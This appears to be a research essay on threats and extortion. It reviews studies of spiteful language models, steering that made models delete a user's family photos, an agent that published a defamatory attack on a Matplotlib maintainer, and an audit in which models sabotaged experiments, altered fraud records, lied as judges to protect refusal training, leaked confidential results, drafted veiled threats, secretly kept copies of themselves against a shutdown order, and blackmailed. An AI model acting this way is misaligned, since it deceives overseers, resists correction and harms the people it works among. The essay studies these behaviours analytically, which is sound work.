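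Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated players, each run by one of four models. All four models punished more often than people did. People became more likely to punish as the division became less equal, and less likely as the price of punishing rose. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high. The price also affected the models' decisions less, and one of them, GPT-3.5, punished more often when the price was higher.

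A player who gives up 9 of his own points to destroy 16 of another player's values each point the other loses at least 0.56 times as much as a point of his own. In the worked case, refusal stops deterring a spiteful threatener once that value reaches 0.15. But a model has no use for points, so giving them up may mean nothing to it. The models also punished unfair divisions much more than fair ones, which suggests that they were following a crude version of a human norm found throughout their training text. All four models are now old, and the two reasoning models among them were more sensitive to how many points punishing took.

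If a threatener of this kind would punish any departure from an equal split, it might also regard a refusal as unfair. Its g would then depend on whether it thought the target owed it something. Liu and colleagues found that models punished more when they first had to rate their own emotions, so how an agent is set up could also affect how vengefully it behaves.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that models weigh such choices as people do. In a ten-round game, four players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund. People contribute less over the rounds, but Qwen 2.5 models kept their contributions steady or raised them. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't exploit an announced last round, when nobody could respond.

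Teo concludes that the models retrieve a style of play that suits the general type of game, and don't revise it in response to what happens. A threatener that worked this way might carry out a threat because threateners in stories do. Refusing wouldn't deter it unless it had also learned that threateners leave known refusers alone.

### Pointless destruction under steering

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) came closer to testing whether models value harm, because they let models destroy something for no reward. They gave Qwen 2.5 models a choice of two buttons. One might permanently delete a user's poems and photos of their children, while the other did nothing. Without steering, the two larger models pressed a harmful button first in 0% to 5% of cases, even though they were told that some of these buttons would relieve their pain.

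These choices are comparable to those in the games where only one player can destroy money, and where 0% to 15.5% of people did so. The comparison is very loose, because deleting family photos is much crueller than destroying a euro, and developers train models not to do such things. Still, the choices are some evidence that ordinary models don't enjoy destruction.

Tagliabue and colleagues then steered the models with a pattern of internal activity found by comparing sentences about pain with other sentences. The 32-billion-parameter model now deleted the photos 75% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter model did so 51% of the time. With random patterns of the same strength, the rates were 13% and 11%, respectively. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to delete either the photos or a spam folder, it chose the photos 94% of the time.

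Other results suggest that this isn't malice, although it looks like it. The steered model was just as willing to delete itself. It almost never chose to send the user a false answer, which a malicious agent might well do. Tagliabue and colleagues also asked it which button was better to press and, in a separate question, which was worse. A model that preferred harm should have called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse, but the steered model never gave that pair of answers. On 52% of prompts, it called the harmful button both better and worse.

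The effect also depended on the exact strength of the steering. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to those of the unsteered model, and at one and a half times the strength, the choices depended on the position of the buttons. Without steering, the model never deleted the photos in 560 choices made after users had insulted, manipulated or dismissed it.

Tagliabue and colleagues think steering weakened the model's usual avoidance of harm, and they don't interpret its choices as a preference for harm. The user would lose the photos whichever explanation is right. But a system with this kind of fault would be closer to a threatener that ignores incentives than to a sadist, and neither paying it nor showing no reaction would do much to stop it.

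### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes the change as a minor potential speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected it because the project requires any new code to involve a human who understands it.

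The agent responded by publishing an attack on him. According to Shambaugh's account in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent searched his past work and personal information for evidence of hypocrisy, and presented invented details as fact. It accused him of prejudice and said he felt threatened by AI. In a second post, it listed lessons it had learned, including to fight back. It later apologised and kept submitting code to other projects.

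*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into changing his decision. If so, the harm was a means to get the code accepted. But nothing in his account suggests that the agent threatened him before he refused, so he had no chance to avoid the attack by giving in. The attack also resembles revenge, and the advice to fight back fits that reading.

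The agent may also have been copying people. Disappointed contributors to software projects sometimes write angry posts about gatekeeping, and a language model can easily produce another one. Shambaugh thinks it doesn't matter to the victim whether an agent is only playing a part. He's right about the damage, but whether the agent is playing a part may affect what it does next. An agent playing an aggrieved programmer might drop the role as soon as someone asks it to apologise.

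A stable preference is particularly hard to establish here because the agent may not have run on a single model. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's anonymous operator says he switched between several AI models. He called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. Shambaugh thought it unlikely that anyone had told the agent to attack him, but he had no way to check.

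The attack took the agent almost no effort, and the project's rule about human involvement didn't prevent it. Shambaugh thought the attack was ineffective, but that the same tactic would work today against someone with more to hide.

### Anthropic's audit of summer 2026

Lynch and colleagues looked for serious misbehaviour by AI agents in an audit that Anthropic published in July 2026. They placed models from six companies in fictional jobs, with another model playing the people around them, and ran each model 20 times in most scenarios. The table shows which model had the highest rate of each of four kinds of behaviour in the main comparison.

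| Behaviour | Highest rate | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging an experiment on an AI model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | To protect the other model's ability to withdraw consent |
| Altering records that could expose a founder's fraud | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20 runs | To do what the user asked |
| Knowingly giving the wrong label when judging another model | Claude Mythos Preview, 85.6% of 90 attempts | To stop training from removing behaviour it approved of |
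| Sending confidential safety results to outsiders | Claude Opus 4.7, 3 of 20 runs | To correct a misleading public claim |

In all of these cases, the harm was a means to something else or a result of obeying the user. The evidence for this is strongest for the wrong labels. The judge had to say whether another model had followed its instructions, and that model had refused on ethical grounds. When a truthful label would have trained future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview lied 85.6% of the time. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the consequence, so that the false label would have discouraged refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%. A model that liked causing trouble for its own sake would have had no reason to change its answer.

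In one case, a user wanted a fellow board member's vote, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel record that could embarrass the board member. It drafted a message that made a veiled threat by hinting at the record, and it pointed out that the user could deny the threat. The user wanted the concession, and the model acted on the user's behalf, so a board member with a reputation for refusing threats could still have deterred the user from asking for the message.

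Lynch and colleagues also wrote a scenario inspired by the Matplotlib case. In the scenario, an operator told an agent running on Gemini to shut down. The agent copied its memory to a public website, and when the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly made another. It deceived the operator to preserve itself, but it didn't attack anyone.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The blackmail was meant to win a concession, so those models were closer to ordinary threateners. Anthropic has since reported much less of this behaviour, although some of the improvement may depend on models detecting the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal signs of detecting a test.

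The audit's rates of misbehavior can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until particular models misbehaved. A model's written reasoning may also misrepresent why it acted. And the scenarios mostly gave models something to protect or somebody to obey, and little opportunity for pointless cruelty. The audit is therefore only weak evidence about how often a model would hurt someone just for the sake of harming them.

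### Future systems

Researchers have shown that current models can imitate malicious characters and can do harm for other reasons, but they haven't found a stable preference for harm. Future systems may be different. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* prioritizes studying how sadism and spite could arise, because a powerful system with such traits could be much worse than one indifferent to people. It also acknowledges that nobody has access to the systems of concern and that no single path to disaster stands out.

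Much depends on whether motives acquired early in training persist. Macé and colleagues consider two possibilities. Early habits might become a lasting goal, and a system that understood its situation could then behave well in training to keep it. A little spite from an early competitive game could survive years of apparently good behaviour this way. Alternatively, the end result might depend only on the final objective and the kinds of solution the system learns most easily, in which case early spite would matter much less. Researchers don't know which is closer to the truth.

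In the mislabelling experiment, the judges lied to stop training from removing a disposition they approved of, in that case a willingness to refuse harmful requests. If a system came to value harm, it might try to protect that preference in the same way. It would then be harder to correct than the models that Wang and colleagues repaired with a few hundred examples.

AI systems would also change what the target's estimate of q means. People differ, so someone who faces many human threateners can expect a fairly steady share of them to be undeterred. Copies of one AI model may all have the same disposition, in which case q among them is probably close to either zero or one. If there is a 5% chance that a widely used model values harm enough to attack known refusers, the target in the worked case still loses an average of 5 per threatener by refusing, compared with 40 by paying, but the harm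 would come all at once. However, researchers can test a model thousands of times before anyone relies on it, which they can't do with a kidnapper.

### Distant agents

A target of acausal extortion can't test the agent she imagines, or survey others like it. Studies of people and language models are relevant only if similar processes shaped the distant agent. Her only evidence about its preferences comes from selection arguments, which are arguments about what kinds of agent evolution, training or deliberate design tend to produce.

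Some of these arguments suggest vengefulness could be common, because almost any agent with rivals benefits if those rivals expect it to retaliate. If distant agents arose through competition, or learned from creatures that did, some may well be vengeful.

General spite towards distant strangers seems less likely. Spite tends to succeed when the victim's loss helps the attacker or its relatives, and an agent that will never meet the target doesn't compete with her for anything. Punishing her, or a copy of her, would take resources that a less spiteful rival could put to better use. An agent might still do it if it had learned to hate its neighbours and wrongly generalised that hatred to strangers, or if it had escaped competition long ago and was free to waste resources.

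These arguments can make one kind of agent seem more likely than another, but they can't determine the value of q. They are consistent with one in ten distant agents being undeterred, or one in a billion. They also don't show whether such an agent would punish the target for refusing or for complying.

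## Protection other than refusal

Refusing a threat denies the threatener what he demanded, but it doesn't change how much he wants to do harm or what he would lose by doing it. Other measures can increase that loss, make the harm less likely to succeed, or give him a reason to hold back. Some of them work against people whom refusal can't deter.

### Penalties and defences

The threatener with g = 30 gains 15 by attacking a known refuser, and the one with g = 130 gains 115. Each is deterred if his expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by how much he minds it, is larger than his gain. If the police catch one attacker in five, the punishment has to be worse than a loss of 75 to deter the first threatener and worse than a loss of 575 to deter the second. Catching more attackers may help more than lengthening their sentences, because people respond much more to the likelihood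 of punishment than to its severity.

A defence, such as a bodyguard or a backup of important files, makes an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose an attacker spends c + k on each attempt, whether or not it works. If a defence blocks a share b of attempts, an attack on a refuser gains him (1 − b)g − c − k on average. The defence deters him only if

b > 1 − (c + k)/g.

It therefore deters the threatener with g = 30 only if it blocks more than half of attempts, and the one with g = 130 only if it blocks about 89%.

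A target who has some of each protection needs less of both. The table assumes that the penalty applies even if the attempt fails.

| Share of attempts blocked | Expected penalty must exceed (g = 30) | Expected penalty must exceed (g = 130) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 115 |
| 25% | 7.5 | 82.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 75% | No penalty needed | 17.5 |
| 90% | No penalty needed | No penalty needed |

A defence can protect the target even when it doesn't deter the attack, whereas a penalty that fails to deter gives her no protection. If the defence blocks 80% of attempts, the threatener with g = 130 still gains 11 on average by trying, but the target's average loss from one attempt falls from 100 to 20. However, the threatener has the same reason to try again after a failure, and after five attempts the chance that at least one has succeeded is 67%. A defence of this strength therefore works much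 better if failed attackers are usually taken into custody.

Penalties also fail against people who don't mind them, such as a fanatic who hopes to die for his cause or a criminal who already faces life in prison. Whatever such a person's g, only a defence or their arrest beforehand protects the target.

A target can also threaten to retaliate. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds a second button to the example in which Alice can pay $500 to destroy Bob's $10,000. Bob can pay $1,000 to press it and destroy $2,000 of Alice's money. If he is certain to do so after an attack, attacking costs Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000. For the attack to be worthwhile, Alice must now value each dollar of Bob's losses at about 23 cents, up from a little over five cents.

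Retaliation works less well the more spiteful Alice is, because she enjoys what it costs Bob. Suppose retaliating costs Bob $1,000 and Alice $2,000. If she values each dollar he loses at $1.30, she gets $1,300 worth of satisfaction, which offsets part of her loss. If she values it at more than $2, the prospect of retaliation makes her more eager to attack. Against a spiteful threatener, Bob should therefore choose retaliation that costs him very little, such as calling the police.

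### Separate penalties for threatening and executing

The law can punish a threat and then punish its execution more severely. Levmore and Porat (2017), in *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions*, argue that lawmakers have four goals when they set these penalties:

1. They want to deter threats, which calls for a high penalty for threatening.
2. They want a threatener who has already made his threat to stop there, which calls for a large gap between the two penalties. Since punishment can only go so high, a large gap may require a fairly low penalty for threatening.
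3. They want victims to disbelieve the threat. A large gap helps here too, because a victim who knows how much the threatener would lose by going further is more likely to refuse.
4. They want victims to disbelieve the promise of safety that comes with the threat. This calls for a low penalty for threatening the same victim again, so that she expects paying to bring another demand.

The gap is especially useful against the threatener with g = 30. After a refusal, he gains 20 by carrying out the threat. If carrying it out adds more than 20 to his expected penalty, he does better to back down. He then has no reason to approach a known refuser, so refusal deters him as it would an ordinary threatener. For the threatener with g = 130, the gap has to be above 120 to have the same effect.

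Raising the penalty for threatening can backfire if it narrows the gap between that penalty and the total penalty for making a threat and carrying it out. Suppose the total expected penalty is 25. Once the target has refused, the threatener with g = 30 loses 5 by going ahead. If the penalty for the threat alone is 3, he backs down. If lawmakers raise it to 8 and leave the total at 25, he loses more by backing down, so he carries out the threat. His threat is now believable, and he can expect to gain 27 from a target who pays 40.

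Weiss (2021) makes this argument about robbery in *The Robber Wants to Be Punished* and concludes that harsher punishment for threats leads to more threats and more robberies. That conclusion depends on whether lawmakers also change the penalty for the completed crime. If they raise both penalties by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and threatening becomes less attractive.

The fourth goal works better against ordinary threateners than against those who value harm. Victims who don't believe that paying will keep them safe will refuse, and an ordinary threatener will then give up. The threatener with g = 30 will attack instead, although both sides would have preferred that the victim pay and he keep his word. Levmore and Porat themselves advise caution with this idea.

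*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* points out that penalties also affect which harmful act an undeterred person chooses. Suppose the threatener with g = 130 could, for the same cost, do a lesser harm of 60, which he values at 78. If the full harm carries an expected penalty of 60 and the lesser harm carries none, he gains 55 from the full harm and 63 from the lesser one. He chooses the lesser harm, and the target loses 60 instead of 100. If both carried the same penalty, he would do the full harm.

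### Paying for restraint

The threatener with g = 30 gains by taking the money and doing the harm anyway, so a single payment protects the target only if something else holds him back. The prospect of more money could do so, and the repeated demands that make blackmail so expensive can therefore also keep the target safe.

Shavell and Spier compare payments that must end by a fixed date with payments that could continue indefinitely. If there is a last payment, the target has no reason to make it, because nothing restrains the threatener after he receives it. She then has no reason to make the second-last payment either, because he would expect no further payment after it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so she pays nothing and he carries out the threat at once. If the payments have no known end, he may keep holding off to receive the next one.

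According to *Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides, each payment has to lie between (1 − δ)b and (1 − δ)v. Here b is what the threatener gains by carrying out the threat, v is what the target loses, and δ, which is less than 1, is what one unit of money in the next period is worth to both sides today. With g = 30, b is 20, because the threatener has already found the target and only has to pay for execution. If v is 100 and δ is 0.95, each payment has to be between 1 and 5.

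The lower limit is slightly too low if the threatener can take a payment and strike immediately afterwards. Only later payments then give him a reason not to strike, so he needs at least (1 − δ)b/δ, or about 1.05. The threatener with g = 130 would need about 6.3 per period, which is more than the target would pay.

Instalments also work only if the threatener is patient. If he values next period's money at only 0.8 of today's, he needs at least 5 per period to hold back, which is the target's limit. So a criminal who expects to die or go to prison soon may be impossible to buy off this way, even if he gains little from doing harm.

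Both sides also have to expect the arrangement to last. The threatener has no reason to wait if he thinks the payments are about to stop, and the target has no reason to pay if she thinks he is about to harm her anyway. Immediate harm without any payment therefore remains an equilibrium even when the payments could go on forever. In *Blackmail*, Leppamaki (2025) also assumes that a blackmailer can't promise not to come back, and finds conditions under which blackmail still succeeds.

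Cities and states have bought peace with payments. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (2004), the economists Michael Schwarz and Konstantin Sonin note that some medieval cities paid stronger neighbours every year. They argue that a steady stream of payments keeps the peace better than a lump sum, unless the lump sum leaves little worth attacking for. According to a legend they mention, the Romans gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which made Rome less attractive to conquer. Giving up the gold would not have protected the Romans if Attila had come to see them suffer.

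Payments can also make the aggressor stronger. Schwarz and Sonin show that a peaceful arrangement may still be possible if both sides care only about average outcomes. But if the weaker side especially fears total defeat, it may prefer to fight early, before its payments have made defeat certain. They suggest this is one reason Britain eventually fought Germany after years of concessions.

The threatener's bargaining power depends on whether he can do the harm a little at a time. If his only option is to do all of it, the target may need to pay only enough to make him wait. If he can take small steps that each carry some risk of disaster, Schwarz and Sonin find that he may be able to extract everything the target would pay to avoid that disaster. A threatener who enjoys harm has a further reason to take small steps, since each gives him some of what he wants without ending the payments.

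The target also needs to know whether the threatener has already carried out the threat. She would find out if a blackmailer published her secret, but a kidnapper can kill a hostage and go on collecting money from a family that doesn't know. Paying in instalments is therefore much safer if the family sees fresh proof of life before each payment. Instalments also limit what the target loses if the threatener breaks his word. If the harm costs her 100 and he strikes after three payments of 2, she has lost 106, compared with 140 if she had paid 40 at the start.

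### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make threats harmless when they are carried out. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who fears death threats and adds a new goal that she cares about intensely, which is to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The hope is that Bob, an extortionist, will threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still pay him, since she hates the idea of the sphere, but if she refuses and he makes it, she survives. A meaningless goal adopted for this purpose is called a surrogate goal.

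The surrogate has to be about as useful to Bob as the original. He would make more threats if making a sphere were much easier than carrying out a death threat, and he would go on threatening his victim's life if it were much harder. He also has to believe that she cares about the sphere, but she has a reason to keep quiet about it, because anyone who knows can threaten her with it.

She may also want to drop the new goal once she has it. If nobody would ever make such a sphere except to extort her, she could end the threats by no longer caring about spheres. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore considers the idea unstable. She could try to bind herself never to change the goal, though a clever agent might find a way around that. An agent that follows a form of logical decision theory wouldn't need to change its values, because it could adopt a policy of treating threats to make spheres as seriously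 as threats to its life.

Surrogate goals are proposed mainly for AI agents that act on someone's behalf, because people can't easily choose what to care about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tests the idea on language models. In one example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob wants his AI agent to take a threat by Alice to burn $100 just as seriously. If she makes that threat instead, and burns the money when the agent refuses, Bob's business is unharmed.

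The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would be equally burdensome for the threatener. They tried several ways of making a model respond the same way to both. Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt worked much less well than fine-tuning the model on examples or splitting the task into three separate requests. In the split version, the model first checked for a surrogate threat, then rewrote it as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Splitting the task had the fewest side effects, because a model that found no surrogate threat answered as it normally would.

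These experiments tested how a target's agent responds, not which threat a threatener would choose. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models that choice. In the model, a threatener targets whichever goal would leave him better off if he had to carry out the threat. In the paper's example, an ordinary threatener loses 10 by carrying out either threat, so a small discount on the surrogate is enough to attract him.

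The threatener with g = 30 gains 20 by doing the real harm and loses 10 by carrying out the surrogate threat. He therefore threatens the real harm unless he is sure the target will pay. He would prefer the surrogate only if carrying it out were worth more than 20 to him. Burning money or making a metal ball is unlikely to be worth that much. For the threatener with g = 130, carrying out the surrogate would have to be worth more than 120.

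Usually only the threatener knows how much he gains from harm itself. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes such private information as a general problem, because a surrogate that seems to the target like the better thing to threaten may seem worse to the threatener. The target can make the surrogate more attractive, but this weakens her bargaining position. In one of Baumann's examples, the threatener's payoffs from the two threats vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If they are equal on average, he chooses the surrogate half the time. If the surrogate is better for him by 2 on average, he chooses it 92% of the time, but the target's bargaining loss is more than three and a half times as large.

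Suppose instead that the target refuses threats of real harm but pays when someone threatens the surrogate. The threatener with g = 30 gains 15 from threatening real harm and 35 from threatening the surrogate, so he would choose the surrogate. But she still loses 40, just as she would by paying him not to do the real harm, and ordinary threateners will threaten the surrogate for the same money. Nothing stops him from taking the 40 and doing the real harm too. The threatener with g = 130 would ignore the surrogate.

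Surrogate goals may work better against spite than against sadism. If the target's surrogate goal is a real hatred of platinum spheres, making one satisfies a purely spiteful threatener. A sadist has no interest in the sphere if it causes the target no suffering, and the surrogate doesn't protect her if the sphere makes her suffer as much as the original harm would. Spite is also a problem when the target is an AI agent working for someone else, because a threatener who hates Bob gains little by frustrating Bob's software.

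Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, an arrangement that leaves nobody worse off, however the conflict would otherwise have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of Chicken. If both drivers dare, they crash and each gets −9. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, he gets 5 and the other gets 1. In their version, one player has an extra move that benefits the other, but he would never normally choose it. By agreeing in advance to use that move and to make payments, the players can bring every payoff halfway to 5. Each then gets −2 from a crash instead of −9, while a lone darer still gets 5. The incentives are in the same proportions as before, so both should play as they would have anyway, and neither needs to know what the other would have done.

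An agreement like this can replace the harm only if there is some outcome that both sides prefer to the harm. Commitments and side payments can therefore help with some payable threateners who are willing to sign and can bind themselves, but they don't make an unpayable threatener payable.

### Concealing what one values

A target can also hide what she cares about. An ordinary threatener needs to find something she would pay 40 to protect, and if he threatens the wrong thing, she can ignore him.

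Against a threatener who values harm, hiding works like a defence that blocks some of his attempts. Suppose he can attack only one of several things, and he gains only if he destroys the one that matters to her. If three things seem equally likely to be the one that matters, the threatener with g = 30 expects to gain only 10 and loses 15 by attacking, so he stays away. She would need nine to deter the threatener with g = 130. She needs more if he can keep guessing.

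Secrecy about what one values might protect a collector who has one treasured painting among many, or a company whose rivals don't know which project it depends on. It can't protect people from physical pain or the loss of their children, because everyone knows they care about those. Secrecy also makes trade harder, since other people can't offer someone what she wants if they don't know what it is.

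A target could also pretend to care about something harmless, such as whether someone makes a particular sphere. This might protect her from a sadist when a real surrogate goal wouldn't. If he believes that the sphere would torment her, he may make it and leave satisfied, although she feels nothing. But he may be good at telling real distress from fake, and if he sees through the act, he will return to the real harm and perhaps want revenge for the trick.

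Pretending to have different values becomes harder as threateners get better at prediction. A threatener who could run an accurate simulation of the target would see what she really values. In acausal extortion, a distant agent that can predict her well enough to extort her probably also knows what would hurt her, and penalties can't reach it.

### Making harm-valuing agents rarer or weaker

The measures described so far protect a target from a threatener who already exists. It may also be possible to reduce the number of people and AI systems that value harm, or to reduce their power.

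One proposal is to keep malevolent people out of powerful positions. Suppose that 2% of candidates for a job are malevolent, and that a test identifies 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Only about 14% of the people it flags would be malevolent, so rejecting them all would be unfair to many good candidates. The real figures could be much worse, because self-report tests are nearly useless when people have strong reasons to lie. Courts, elections and a free press avoid this problem because they make it riskier for any ruler to do harm, without anyone having to know his motives. They help less once a ruler controls them.

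For AI systems, Macé and colleagues suggest that developers judge each agent in training by its own score rather than by whether it beats the others. Giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 4 is worthwhile only if training rewards the agent with more than a quarter of a point for each point the rival loses. Developers could also reward agents for helping others. If training adds 0.4 for each point a rival loses but also deducts 0.2 for it, the net reward of 0.2 is too small to make the sacrifice worthwhile.

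Macé and colleagues also recommend training on fewer zero-sum games and games like Chicken. Tasks that teach the same skills without rewarding spite could replace them, although some safety methods, such as debate between two models, depend on contests. Developers could filter out examples of pointless retaliation and ask human demonstrators not to provide any. They could also search for situations that provoke a system into conflict and penalise it for spiteful responses.

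Macé and colleagues report no experiments testing whether these changes reduce spite, and they aren't confident that developers could control the motives of a system whose training has otherwise gone wrong. They still think the work is worthwhile, partly because some of the changes may require few resources and be easy for developers to accept.

The evidence about malicious characters in language models is better. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000 training examples to see how much bad data a model could tolerate. A model trained on health advice became mildly misaligned when 25% of the answers were wrong, while one trained on computer code did so at 75%. The internal component that represents a toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the model still passed every behavioural test. Filtering therefore doesn't have to be perfect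 to help, and developers may be able to detect a problem before it affects what a model writes.

Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code by training it further on just 120 examples of secure code. The same amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but some kinds hadn't fully returned to normal even after about 720 examples. Steering the model away from the toxic persona also suppressed the malice, without further training.

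The repair worked on malice that the researchers had created with brief training and could easily detect. Wang and colleagues say this result doesn't show that light training would fix other kinds of misalignment. The result also suggests that such training may be easy to undo, whether it made a model malicious or repaired it. Anyone who can fine-tune a repaired model could make it malicious again, and Lulla and colleagues gave models cruel personalities with as few as 36 questionnaire items.

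The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that shaping a model's character could help where direct training fails. For example, it may be impossible to design tasks that a model can't cheat on, and punishing bad behaviour may only teach the model to hide it. A model with a better character might behave well even in situations nobody thought to train for. If developers fail to align a system, they might at least prevent it from being sadistic.

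The idea of a character may not fit future systems. Intense training could produce the same behaviour whatever character a model started with, or give it a character too unlike any human's for people to understand. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that this work is something of a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's.

### Side effects of reducing spite

Making an agent less spiteful could make it easier to exploit, because other agents who know that it doesn't want revenge may offer it worse deals or threaten it more often. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know how spiteful it is, or may have committed to a strategy before finding out. They also expect the training changes to matter most when alignment has failed, and people may not mind if a misaligned system gets a worse deal.

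The argument about ignorance is less convincing for a widely used model, which a rival could test thousands of times. However, an agent doesn't have to enjoy harm to refuse a demand. A known policy of refusal protects it from ordinary threateners, and a reputation for spite mainly adds a threat of retaliation. An agent could also retaliate for a purpose, without wanting the harm for its own sake.

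That raises the problem of how willing an AI system should be to punish. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to cooperate with them. They think a system should punish to deter bad behaviour, not because it wants wrongdoers to suffer. The two motives can be hard to distinguish, since both lead to punishment in ordinary cases.

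Researchers could try to test whether a system punishes to deter or because it wants the harm itself by offering it a punishment that nobody will hear about. A secret punishment can't deter anyone, so a system that still chooses it probably wants the harm itself, or has learned a rule about what wrongdoers deserve. People might fail this test, since they often take revenge without considering deterrence. A system that learned from human judgements could pick up the same habit, so telling it to punish only when necessary may not be enough.

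The case for sadism is weaker than the case for a willingness to retaliate. An agent that is prepared to frustrate a bully's plans may be harder to push around, but it doesn't need to want the bully to suffer. In principle, developers could discourage the desire to see others suffer and leave some willingness to retaliate. In people, though, the two traits tend to occur together, and nobody has shown that training can remove one from a model without affecting the other.

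Studying sadism could help to spread it. Very few agents would cause extreme suffering for its own sake, so if even a few people got the idea from warnings about it, the harm might outweigh the benefit of the warnings. Language models also learn from what people publish about malicious AI, although Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the text affects whether it makes the models malicious. Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping such material out of training data and publishing their methods without vivid descriptions of cruelty. Developers can also stop rewarding agents for harming their rivals, which doesn't require mentioning sadism.
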